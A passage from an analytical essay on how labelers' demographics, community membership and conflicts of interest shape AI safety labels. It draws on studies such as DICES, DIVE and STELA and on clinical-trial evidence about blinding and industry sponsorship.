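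tendency to answer "unsafe" = baseline + conversation + labeler + group traits.

The conversation term is high for replies that nearly everyone finds alarming. The labeler term measures how strict one person is in general. The model estimates all the terms together, so it attributes a difference to a group trait only if individual strictness and the choice of conversations explain it less well. The model gives a wide range for the effect of a group with few members.

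Single traits explained little. With the other traits held constant, race and ethnicity alone made no clear difference, except in a catch-all category of seven people. Under the model, there was an 89% chance that men and women differed, but only a 38% chance that the difference was large.

Combining gender and ethnicity gave clearer results. South Asian women were more likely than White labelers of either sex to report a problem. East Asian women were less likely to, by an estimated 53.5% compared with White men. An average over all women, or over all Asian labelers, would blend these two tendencies. Averages can even hide such differences completely. Suppose that in one ethnic group women flag 40% of replies and men 20%, while in another women flag 20% and men 40%. If all four subgroups are the same size, women, men and both ethnic groups each flag 30%, so an analyst who looked at one trait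 at a time would find no difference.

Some of the more striking results rest on very few people. As conversations went from benign to extreme, the estimated chance that an Indigenous labeler would call them unsafe rose from 20% to 53%, compared with a rise of 11 percentage points for White labelers. Only ten labelers were Indigenous, and those without a college education seemed about three times as likely as White labelers to report unsafe content. The plausible range for that estimate ran from 0.79 times to almost 16 times, so there may be no difference. The paper also contradicts itself on age, reporting fewer "safe" labels from older people in one passage and concluding in another that younger people were more likely to answer "unsafe".

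The model also had no term for country, although more than half of the labelers in the larger set lived in India. Some of the apparent effect of South Asian identity may therefore reflect where people lived. Combining traits helps to explain who disagrees, but Homan and colleagues acknowledge that the version of the model with combined traits predicted labels about as well as the version with separate ones.

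Before the analysis, the researchers removed 31 labelers as unreliable. One warning sign was an unusually high rate of disagreement with the other labelers. The researchers inspected each suspicious case by hand, which should have protected some sincere dissenters, but a filter like this can still remove people whose differing views a diversity study is meant to capture.

### How a panel's makeup decides a label

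In one DICES conversation, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot answered cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 labelers, 61 called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of the 23 Black labelers called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White labelers. They suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the difference.

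Suppose a company asks 25 White and 10 Black labelers to label the reply, and they vote at those rates. Nine of the 25 White labelers and seven of the 10 Black labelers say "unsafe". That is 16 of 35, so the gold label is "safe". If the company adds ten more Black labelers, 23 of 45 say "unsafe" and the gold label becomes "unsafe". With only these two groups, the gold label is "safe" whenever White labelers make up more than about 59% of the panel.

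Ordinary panels are much smaller, so luck plays a part as well. If a company drew five people at random from the two groups, the chance of an "unsafe" majority would depend on the mix:

| White members | Black members | Chance that the majority says "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 36% |
| 3 | 2 | 49% |
| 2 | 3 | 63% |
| 1 | 4 | 75% |
| 0 | 5 | 84% |

Hiring more labelers with the same background does not help, because a larger panel gives that group's majority answer more consistently. An all-White panel of 25 would reach an "unsafe" majority about 7% of the time, compared with 25% for an all-White panel of five.

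Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so it is not typical. With groups this small, a few gaps this wide would appear by chance among 350 conversations. The conversation's subject makes a real difference between the two groups plausible, but the percentages are rough.

### Inferring each labeler's rules

A multilevel model can show that two groups differ without showing what in the conversation they reacted to. The method Oesterling and colleagues developed to infer each labeler's rules also uses the conversation's text.

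To build a vocabulary, the researchers had GPT-4o list every safety-relevant word and phrase in an existing dataset, then merged the near-duplicates into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". Software tags each text with the concepts it contains, about ten on average. For each labeler, the researchers then fit a simple model that assumes a text is safe unless its concepts count against it. One version adds up the concepts' weights, and another uses a list of rules and labels a text "unsafe" if it matches any of them. Since every labeler's model uses the same vocabulary, a researcher can compare two people by listing the rules that only one of them seems to follow.

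To check the method, the researchers instructed one AI labeler to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted models recovered the difference. Accuracy for five AI labelers on two datasets ranged from 71% to 83%, sometimes falling short of the headline figure of over 80%. For one labeler, the rules identified only 47% of the items it had marked unsafe. Human labelers may be harder to predict because they get tired and change their minds.

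For DICES, Oesterling and colleagues added concepts that describe what the user and the chatbot did, such as asking a follow-up question. Comparing individuals with the expert gold labels, they found three patterns in replies that the experts had passed:

- Some labelers marked a reply unsafe because the user had said something harmful, though the instructions asked only about the chatbot's reply.
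- Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user.
- Others objected to friendly follow-up questions, which can invite more talk about a harmful topic.

The researchers class only the first pattern as a misreading. The other two show that the policy is unclear about whether dodging a racist remark is good enough. But misreading is hard to distinguish from disagreement using labels alone. Someone who marked the lynching reply unsafe may have been judging the user, or may have understood the instructions and found the chatbot's cheerfulness appalling. The analysis also used labels from all 123 people, which would include the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had set aside for poor work, so some apparent misreadings could be carelessness.

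Labelers also differed by age and education in how they judged particular replies. When a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot responded kindly before moving on to Mount Everest, millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older labelers tended to accept it. College-educated labelers objected to a reply suggesting tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice, but those with less education did not. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age or education caused these differences.

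Most groups considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority considered safe. The researchers suggest adding the smaller groups' extra rules to the majority's model, so that it flags whatever any group would flag. This would recover objections that a majority vote erases. But these models contain only rules for calling a conversation unsafe, so the combined model would not reflect the view of a group that finds the majority too strict.

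### Images, and harm to other people

Five of the eight DICES researchers later helped build DIVE, a dataset of AI-generated images. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 labelers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each of 1,000 images was rated, together with the prompt that produced it, by 20 to 30 or more of these labelers. Agreement corrected for chance was low, at 0.24, but it would presumably be higher on ordinary images, because the researchers deliberately picked images on which earlier labelers had disagreed.

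Combinations of traits also mattered here. Black labelers under 44 agreed with one another more than with labelers outside their group, by a ratio of 1.39 in the younger age group and 1.30 in the older. For women as a whole, the ratio was 1.04, which is almost no difference.

Rastogi and colleagues simulated small panels to see how this would affect an actual evaluation. For each image, they repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each panel's ratings, and identified the images on which the two panels usually reached opposite results. Of 450 images chosen to test for bias, South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged between 24 and 28 that the comparison panels passed. White panels passed 17 that the comparison panels flagged. Changing the panel therefore changed about one label in 20, in a set chosen for disagreement.

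Five people trained in safety policy had already labeled each image. Compared with the DIVE labelers, their majority vote missed many cases of bias, though it did better on violence and sexual content. This is the reverse of DICES, where the policy experts were stricter. The method may partly explain the difference, because Rastogi and colleagues used the higher of each labeler's two ratings, one for how harmful the labeler found the image and one for how harmful others would find it. They also had no information about the policy raters' backgrounds, so they could not tell whether training or background had caused the gap.

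When labelers rated harm to themselves, a Black labeler would give a higher score than a White one 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. When they rated harm to others, the figure fell to 53%. The gap between women and men also narrowed, with the figure falling from 55% to 52%. People seem partly able to anticipate reactions they do not share. A company whose staff have similar backgrounds could therefore benefit somewhat from asking them whether other people would object, though the staff would still have to know enough about those people to guess.

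DIVE labelers could also explain their ratings, and *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the 5,372 comments they left. Many gave reasons outside the official categories of bias, violence and sexual content, such as that distorted faces were scary or that an image did not match its prompt. Fear was the emotion labelers mentioned most often, sometimes about images they had rated as not harmful. The prompt for one image described red paint over a sleeping man. Some labelers saw a man covered in blood, while others accepted that it was paint, so the label depended on whether they trusted the image or the prompt.

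A third of the labelers wrote no comments, and 14% wrote more than 20 each, so the comments overrepresent people with a lot to say. They are still good evidence that two labelers can choose the same score for unrelated reasons, and that a company that keeps only the scores will not notice.

### Asking labelers to examine their own position

Labelers might at least be able to show how their backgrounds influence their judgments. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Label from Somewhere* with 30 crowdworkers, who judged whether a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement were fair. The workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability and how these had affected their lives. After rating each text, they highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each passage with the parts of their identity that seemed relevant, and wrote a short explanation.

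Several workers changed their minds on a second look. One woman rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual speakers. A line promising the customer "flawless fairness" encouraged one woman who was unhappy with her skin, but another woman took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough. Gender alone would not have predicted either response, and recording the workers' reasons preserves information that a demographic form would miss.

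The exercise took an average of 32 minutes for two short texts, including the introduction, compared with a typical two minutes per conversation in DICES. One man found it emotional to remember his childhood, a White woman felt guilty about her advantages, and some people wrote only a word or two. The study had no comparison group and tested fairness, not safety, so it cannot show that reflection improves labels. A company could reserve a similar exercise for replies on which its labelers have already disagreed, and should let people decline.

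### How little traits reveal about one person

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against explaining labels by demographics. The researchers trained a language model to predict how particular people would label a text, using 147,297 labels from five datasets, including the smaller DICES set. Different versions of the model received the text alone, the text with the labeler's age, gender, race and education, or the text with an ID number for the labeler.

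For labelers whose other labels were in the model's training data, traits improved the predictions somewhat, but the ID number improved them much more. Adding traits to the ID number didn't improve the predictions further. For labelers with no labels in the training data, traits were almost useless.

Orlikowski and colleagues then found that traits had helped mainly with labelers whose combination of traits nobody else in the data shared. If a dataset contains only one Black man in his early thirties with a graduate degree, those four traits are enough to identify him. For labelers with common combinations, traits gave no consistent benefit. The model had learned the labeling habits of individuals and little that applied to groups.

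This does not refute the group differences in DICES and DIVE, because a real difference between groups can still be of little use in predicting one person's label. For the lynching reply, someone who guessed that every Black labeler said "unsafe" and every White labeler did not would be right about 32 of 48 people, or 67%. Guessing "unsafe" for everybody would be right about 25, or 52%. The gain is modest even though Homan and colleagues picked this conversation for its racial divide, and on most conversations it would be close to zero. But a panel's majority vote magnifies a small tendency, which is how the chance of an "unsafe" label could range from 25% to 84%.

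The experiment was also limited by its size. For DICES, the model was trained on 86 people's labels and tested on 25 others', so there were few examples of any combination of four traits. A difference confined to one item in 20 would also hardly change accuracy across all texts. The study does undermine the shortcut of asking an AI model to stand in for a group. Rastogi and colleagues tried this by telling a small model to rate images as, for example, an Asian woman of a certain generation would. The correlation with real members of the groups rose from about 0.02 to 0.23, still far too weak for the model to replace them.

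### What this means for a uniform staff

Suppose a developer's safety team has no financial interest in the results, but its members attended similar universities, live in the same city and have similar views. Their labels would probably match anyone else's on most replies. The exceptions could still change a published figure substantially, because failures are rare. If the team reports that 2% of replies were unsafe, and a more varied panel would have flagged another 1% of replies, the reported rate is a third too low.

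Measuring agreement within the team would not reveal this problem, just as it would not reveal the effect of a shared financial stake. Excluding shareholders would not help either, because the team has none.

Readers also could not correct for the error by assuming that the team was too lenient, because shared background and training, unlike a financial stake, could make labels stricter or more lenient depending on the material. The policy experts in DICES were stricter than ordinary labelers, while the policy raters in DIVE were more lenient about bias.

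It is less clear which similarities among labelers matter most. The evidence is strongest for ethnicity, particularly in combination with gender or age. Education made little difference for most groups in Homan and colleagues' analysis. DICES recruited in two countries, but the multilevel model did not isolate the effect of location. Neither DICES nor DIVE recorded people's political or moral outlook. That omission may be serious, since Orlikowski and colleagues found that individuals differ in ways their demographic traits do not capture. NVIDIA's twelve or so annotators, for instance, all lived in the United States and came mostly from creative writing, and recruiting for ethnic variety alone would not have changed either similarity.

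Employees also share training, and none of these studies separates its effect from that of background. An experiment could do so by recruiting people of varied backgrounds, training a random half of them in a company's safety policy, and having everyone label the same replies. If the trained half converged on the staff's answers whatever their backgrounds, hiring a wider mix of employees would do little to change the labels, and the company would need some labelers who had never learned its policy.

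## Affected communities as labelers

Even a varied panel can outvote the people a reply would hurt most. If one labeler in 20 is deaf, the gold label for a joke about deaf people will nearly always reflect what hearing people think of it. Some researchers would therefore let members of the affected group decide the label, or at least record their judgment separately. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) give two reasons: these people would suffer most from the statement, and they probably know most about the harm it does.

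### What members notice and what they stand to lose

The argument for using affected communities as labelers holds only if community members notice harms that outsiders miss and agree with one another enough to produce a usable label. Their stake in the result must also improve their labels, or at least give them a better claim to decide.

In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate social media comments for toxicity on a ten-point scale. Each person rated up to ten comments from a set of 200, of which 175 were ableist, meaning that they demeaned disabled people. Disabled people gave the ableist comments an average of 7.07, non-disabled people gave them 6.01, and three commercial toxicity filters averaged only 2.46. Most of the ableist comments were subtle, such as praise for being "so brave" to live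 with a disability, which an outsider might take as a compliment.

The researchers found many of these comments by searching for posts in which disabled people had complained about ableism, so the gap might be smaller for comments that nobody had complained about. When asked about ableism instead of toxicity, however, GPT-4, Claude and Llama gave higher ratings than disabled people did, especially to harmless comments.

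The effect of a stake is harder to judge, because a missed harm and a false alarm may cost different people. Suppose a labeler thinks that missing a harmful reply would cost M and wrongly flagging a harmless one would cost F. It makes sense to mark a reply unsafe whenever the chance that it is harmful exceeds

F / (F + M).

Someone whom harmful replies would hurt might consider missing one four times as bad as flagging a harmless reply, and so flag anything with more than a 20% chance of being harmful. A product manager who considers both mistakes equally bad would flag only replies with more than a 50% chance. The two could agree on how likely the harm is and still give different labels, so stricter labels from an affected group don't prove that its members noticed something others missed.

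### Reclaimed slurs

Some gay and transgender people joke or show solidarity using words that others have used to insult them. A filter meant to protect them can silence them by removing these posts, or fail to shield them from abuse by letting real insults through. Members of these groups therefore have reason to care about both kinds of mistake.

For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) took 109 posts by non-binary Twitter users and made several versions of each by swapping in different slurs. They recruited six transgender or non-binary labelers and had two of them label each version. The labelers judged whether the version would be harmful if its author belonged to the group that the slur targets, and whether it would be harmful if the author did not. They marked 15.5% of the versions harmful if the author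 was a member of the group and 82.4% if the author was not.

The guidelines may have caused much of that gap. They listed nine kinds of harm that only an outsider could cause, including using a slur as an insult, and just two that anyone could cause. The labelers might have drawn a weaker distinction if they had used their own definitions.

The five AI models flagged far too many posts by members. GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the posts that the labelers considered harmful, but only 18% of its flags were correct. When the researchers told it that the author was a member and showed it four worked examples, 31% of its flags were correct. Dorn and colleagues chose posts that Detoxify, one of the five models, scored as highly toxic, so the test probably exaggerates at least that model's false alarms.

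The study had no outside labelers for comparison, so it cannot show that human outsiders over-flag too. Fleisig and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that offers some evidence that outsiders do. In that experiment, labelers were less likely to call text in African American English offensive if they knew that it was in that dialect or that the author was probably Black.

Members of a community also disagree with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 people for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* through networks for Black, queer and women AI researchers. Each labeled 100 posts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.21 for a slur against women, 0.15 for one against gay people and 0.06 for one against Black people. Missing context was one cause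 of disagreement. For example, one post mentioned women who wanted "a lemonade moment", which one labeler took as a reference to Beyoncé and another considered nonsense.

Dorn's labelers agreed much more than Chance's, with a kappa of 0.80 for posts by community members. The two studies used different posts, and Dorn and colleagues removed 88 versions on which their labelers had flatly contradicted each other. They also gave labelers a detailed definition of harm, while Chance and colleagues gave no training and asked whether people would want a post reported as hate speech. As in the Twitter experiment that compared detailed rules with personal opinion, a shared definition probably accounts for some of the agreement. High agreement within a community may therefore partly reflect the views of whoever wrote the definition.

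Chance and colleagues conclude that membership in the affected community does not by itself guarantee a reliable gold label. Evaluators can still use the share of members who object to a post, as these researchers did to test Perspective, Google's comment filter. When labelers assumed the author was Black, Perspective's scores for posts containing the slur against Black people differed from the share of labelers who would report them by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference was 0.14 when they assumed the author was not Black. The filter was much closer to the labelers' view of outsiders' posts, which puts Black users at greater risk of having harmless posts removed. Only six people labeled that slur, so the exact figures are uncertain.

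### Simulated juries

Few companies have labelers from every group that a text might target, so Fleisig and colleagues built a system to predict the missing ratings. One part identifies the group a text targets. Another predicts how offensive a particular person would find the text, on a scale from 0 to 4, based on their demographic traits and answers to a survey about online life. The researchers used a dataset of more than 100,000 texts, each rated by five people.

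The system's predictions of the targeted group's average rating were off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model that had no information about the raters. The system was weakest at identifying the targeted group. In 100 texts the researchers checked by hand, it identified exactly the right groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time.

The system may have learned about individuals more than groups, as Orlikowski and colleagues found with other models. Fewer than 9% of the combinations of traits and survey answers belonged to more than one person, so a full profile usually identified one person. But a version that used only race, social media habits and opinions on whether toxic posts are a problem also improved the predictions. An average of 31 people shared each of those combinations, so group patterns seem to have helped too. Fleisig and colleagues recommend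 using the predictions to decide which texts to show to members of the affected groups, not to replace those members.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used the same dataset to let the person running a filter choose whose judgment counts. That person fills 12 jury seats by gender, race and politics, and can reserve some for a group the comment concerns. The system draws labelers who fit the seats, predicts how each would rate the comment and averages the predictions. It does this for 100 juries and takes the median, so that one unusual jury cannot determine the result.

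Sixteen moderators of online communities designed juries with 2.9 times as large a share of non-White members as the original dataset. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of a standard filter's decisions about whether a comment was toxic, mostly on comments that had already divided the labelers. Some of these reversals may have come from better predictions rather than from the juries' makeup, because the standard filter was a different and less accurate model. Running the jury system with the dataset's original mix of labelers would separate the two effects.

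The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. Suppose men would rate a comment 0.7 on average, women would rate it 1.7, and an average above 1 counts as toxic. A jury of nine men and three women averages 0.95 and passes the comment, while a jury of eight men and four women averages 1.03 and flags it. A critic could use this to show that one seat decided the result, but a developer could also use it to find a jury that gives the answer it wants.

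Gordon and colleagues urge organizations to publish the makeup of their juries and let the public try out different ones. They also warn that a platform could blame the jury for decisions it is still responsible for itself.

### How STELA turned discussions into rules

Whoever writes the guidelines has more discretion than the labelers, so affected communities might gain more influence by helping to write the guidelines. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), all at Google DeepMind, tried this in *STELA*. They recruited 44 people from four US groups: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians.

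Outside experts first listed common kinds of abuse against each group. The researchers had a language model use these lists to write conversations in which a user provokes a chatbot. They then picked six to ten borderline examples for each session. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were and explained their ratings. They then discussed the examples for 90 minutes with a professional moderator and rated them again. Each community had two sessions, and the first group could suggest missing themes for the second.

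Two researchers turned the participants' objections into rules. For example, a complaint that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgmental toward the user. The researchers merged similar rules from different sessions, leaving 38, and had outside experts check the wording against what participants had said.

The researchers then sorted these rules, and three sets written by developers, into ten categories. Claude's rules came from Anthropic, Llama 2's from Meta, and those for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot, from DeepMind itself. The table gives the share of each set in five of the categories:

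| | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless: no threats, harassment or dangerous content** | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| **Impartial: no bias or taking sides** | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| **Helpful: useful answers with enough context** | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| **Humble: no unfounded assumptions** | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| **Factual: correct information** | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |

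One example shows why participants cared about humility. A user from rural Southeast Asia asked about scholarships, and the chatbot replied that five years as a software engineer meant the user was "no longer considered underprivileged". A participant objected that the answer could discourage someone from pursuing a degree. A labeler looking for insults or threats would probably have marked it as safe.

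The differences between the rule sets partly reflect which conversations the researchers showed participants. They left out the most toxic ones to spare the participants, which could explain why few of the rules concern threats or dangerous content. The participants also didn't write the rules or have to agree on them. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such rules prevent more harm than a developer's own.

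### Objections to community labels

Community members' interests can also bias their labels. Members of a religious group might label fair criticism of its leaders as hateful, and activists might want a company's chatbot to look worse than it is. But a person's wish to avoid abuse overlaps with the purpose of a safety test much more than an employee's wish for a higher share price does. If an evaluator reports that 9 of 12 deaf labelers objected to a reply, readers can also guess how the labelers' interests might have affected the result and compare it with other people's labels. They cannot do this when a company combines its employees' labels into a single failure rate without mentioning that the employees own shares. Disclosure does not make a label correct, though, and companies could disclose their employees' stakes in the same way.

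A handful of people cannot represent a whole community. If four of six randomly chosen members call a post harmful, the true share in the community could plausibly be from 30% to 90%, and volunteers are not a random sample. People also belong to several groups at once. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites a study in which Black participants rated chatbot replies as more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them higher than liberals did. It is unclear which of these groups should represent a Black liberal. Recruiting more people and publishing how their ratings differed would help with both problems.

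Some community members may also lack the relevant knowledge. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang that community members checked, excluded the answers of one labeler who had limited English and did not know the slang. This was sensible, but whoever decides which labelers to exclude gains some control over the labels.

Labeling can expose people to the harm it is supposed to prevent, because they may spend hours reading insults aimed at people like themselves. DeepMind warned participants, made the questions about each example optional, and chose milder material. Milder material protects participants, but a test that leaves out the worst replies cannot show how a model handles them. Fleisig and colleagues add that people in countries that persecute their group may not be safe if they identify themselves to a researcher.

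Community labeling also leaves much of the developer's own conflict of interest in place, because the developer usually still picks and pays the groups. DeepMind chose STELA's four communities partly because it could recruit them easily, and its staff selected the conversations and drafted the rules. Participants earned $150 each, too little to make most people dependent on the company. The choice of groups and questions is a bigger concern than the payment, since a company could avoid communities it expects to be critical or ask only about harms its model handles well.

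### Which safety questions suit community labels

Outside organizations can take over some of these choices. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) asked five Indian health organizations what people want to know from chatbots and what a good answer looks like. Paid speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam then wrote 810 questions, and 23 speakers judged three models' answers for clarity, helpfulness, completeness and apparent accuracy. Microsoft's research lab in India helped run the study, but Microsoft made none of the three models. The health organizations worked unpaid, which kept them financially independent but limited them to a few hours of interviews.

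Two AI graders gave nearly every answer top marks, while the human labelers were more critical. The graders' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the human ratings. Because the graders' scores varied so little, the low correlation does not show who was right, but it suggests that a company could not safely replace these labelers with either grader.

Evaluating advice often requires both community members and professionals. Hamna and colleagues drafted examples from the interviews to guide the question writers. In one, an imagined patient whose gynecologist tells her mother everything wants to change doctors without awkwardness. People from similar families can tell whether a suggested solution would work. The speakers themselves wrote other questions, including whether papaya leaves help with dengue fever. The researchers asked labelers whether answers to such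 questions seemed trustworthy, but a clinician would have to judge whether they were correct.

Affected communities are best suited to labeling abuse and stereotypes, because the harm depends largely on how the people targeted experience the words. They are poorly suited to labeling weapons content. A pathogen could threaten everyone, so no particular community knows more about the harm, and vetted specialists should label instructions for making one.

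Judging whether a model can do AI research likewise requires technical tests and experience of the work. None of STELA's rules dealt with long-term model capabilities, although some of Claude's did. The public has a good claim to help set the threshold for acceptable risk from such a model, but a labeler's job is to judge whether a model has crossed it.

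## Remedies tested in clinical trials and pollution audits

No published study has measured how much a stake in the result changes safety labels, but medical researchers have measured a similar effect. Many clinical trials depend on someone judging whether a wound has healed or a depression has lifted. In some, two people have assessed the same patients, one knowing who received the new treatment and one not. Psychologists have tested whether people who work for one side can judge fairly when paid to do so, and economists have changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories in India.

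### Two assessors for the same patients

In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) found 21 trials with usable results, covering 4,391 patients, in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. Most outcomes required judgment, such as how severe a patient's angina was or whether a fracture had healed. Since both assessors saw essentially the same patients, differences between patients cannot explain why their verdicts differed.

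The researchers compared odds ratios, defined here as the odds of treatment failure in the group that got the new treatment divided by the odds in the control group. A lower ratio makes the treatment look better. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 36% lower than the blinded assessors', with a plausible range of 4% to 57%.

A few labels can produce a bias of this size. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and blinded assessors count 30 unhealed wounds in the treatment group and 40 in the control group. The odds ratio is (30/70) / (40/60), or 0.64. If an unblinded assessor labels 8 of the 30 unhealed wounds as healed, changing only 8 of the 200 labels, the ratio falls by about a third, to 0.42. In the real trials, changing the results of a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients,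 so fairly high agreement did not rule out a substantial bias.

Unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures in both groups:

| | Failures, blinded assessors | Failures, unblinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New treatment** | 649 | 421 | 35% fewer |
| **Control** | 686 | 563 | 18% fewer |
| **Both groups** | 1,335 | 984 | 26% fewer |

Leniency toward both groups in a trial partly cancels out, but it would not in a safety evaluation that reports a single failure rate, because there is no control group. If labelers missed 26% of failures, a true rate of 4% would become a measured rate of about 3%. When a developer compares its new model with an old one, as OpenAI did with its clinicians' grades, the closer parallel is the extra leniency toward the new treatment in a trial.

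Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues also found a similar bias when assessors used rating scales. Their 2013 paper, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, pooled 16 trials with 2,854 patients and found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by 68% (plausible range 14% to 230%). *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a 27% exaggeration for outcomes measured as the time until an event.

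These figures measure the effect of knowing which treatment a patient received, not the effect of having money at stake. Some assessors may have been neutral, and others may have badly wanted the treatment to work. Hróbjartsson and colleagues rated how involved each unblinded assessor was in the trial and found no clear link with the size of the bias, but 21 trials are too few to settle whether one exists. The blinded and unblinded assessors also sometimes worked differently. In some trials of wrinkle treatments, for example, the blinded assessors judged photographs while the doctor who gave the treatment looked at the patient's face.

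The bias also varied greatly between trials, and in one it probably ran in the opposite direction. The researchers therefore advise against using their average to correct other results. For the same reason, raising a developer's published failure rate by a third would not be a sound correction.

### Why a larger study found no effect

A much larger study, co-written by Hróbjartsson, found no such bias. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as MetaBLIND, compared blinded and unblinded trials on the same question. It used 142 meta-analyses, which each combine the results of several trials, covering 1,153 trials in total. For outcomes that depended on an assessor's judgment, the ratio between the two groups' odds ratios was 1.01 (plausible range 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no difference and a lower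 number means that unblinded trials made treatments look better. Blinding patients or the people who treated them also made no clear difference on average.

Both results can be right because they come from different comparisons. The earlier studies compared two assessors within one trial, while MetaBLIND compared separate trials, which also differed in their patients, doctors and methods. For example, strictly run trials of a drug might use blinding and correctly report an odds ratio of 0.60. Looser trials, where patients often skip doses, might not use blinding and would report 0.75 if their assessors were unbiased. If unblinded assessors lower that ratio by a fifth, the looser trials also report 0.60. The comparison then shows no effect of blinding, even though every unblinded trial is biased.

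Moustgaard and colleagues think this kind of masking is possible, but they expect quality differences between trials to exaggerate the effect of blinding more often than hide it. They also suggest other explanations. Their method required a mix of blinded and unblinded trials on the same question, which leaves out subjects where researchers consider blinding so important that they always use it. Some supposedly blinded assessors may have worked out who got the treatment. The range of 0.86 to 1.18 is also wide enough to include a modest bias.

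The within-trial studies are limited too, because few trials use two sets of assessors. Researchers may be more likely to use two sets when they already suspect a problem, so the bias in those trials may be larger than usual.

Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, later reviewed 47 studies of blinding. They combined three sets of within-trial comparisons, covering 83 trials, and found a ratio of 0.86 (range 0.81 to 0.92), an exaggeration of about 14%, well below the earlier 36%. They had moderate confidence in this result and less in the comparisons between trials, most of which had not adjusted for other differences. The average bias seems most likely to be real but modest, because the within-trial comparisons hold the patients constant. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding wherever it is feasible.

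Evidence on side effects is the closest medical parallel to a safety evaluation. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports that odds ratios for harm were about 32% lower in trials that did not blind patients than in trials that did, so the drugs looked safer. The figure was the same for trials that did not blind the people giving care. In MetaBLIND, which included 139 trials that measured harms, treatments also looked 36% safer in trials that were not double-blind, but that result could be due to chance. Both papers compare different trials, so their findings have the weakness already described.

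Blinding should be easier in labeling than in medicine, because an evaluator can remove everything but the text from a chatbot's reply, whereas a surgical scar can reveal which treatment a patient received. Employees testing their own company's model will still know whose replies they are reading unless the evaluator mixes in replies from other models, and even then they may recognize their own model's style. Blinding also does not correct a labeling guideline that is too lenient.

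### Research paid for by the maker

According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials. The studies compared trials paid for by a product's maker with other trials. In the review, *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reported that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The evidence on harms was too limited to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

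Sponsored trials could have more favorable results than others even if everyone involved were impartial. Large trials are expensive, so a sensible company pays for one only when earlier research suggests that the drug will work, while a university team may choose a question because the answer is uncertain. The Cochrane review also found that sponsored studies were at least as well designed as others by the usual criteria, and more likely to report satisfactory blinding.

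But those criteria do not cover everything a sponsor can influence. A company can compare its drug with a weak dose of a competitor's, measure the outcome on which the drug does best, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Sponsors often have enough control to do this. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*. Academic authors had entered the data without the involvement of the sponsor or a contract research company in only one of them. This shows that sponsors have the opportunity to bias results, but it does not show how often they do so.

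Research on drinks offers some evidence against the innocent explanation, because a juice company does not choose its product from hundreds of candidates after years of laboratory tests. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded entirely by industry had an unfavorable result, compared with 7 of the 19 with mixed funding or no industry funding. If funding made no difference, a difference this large would arise less than 1% of the time. But drinks companies can still choose to study questions on which their product is likely to do well, so the results could reflect either biased research or careful selection of questions.

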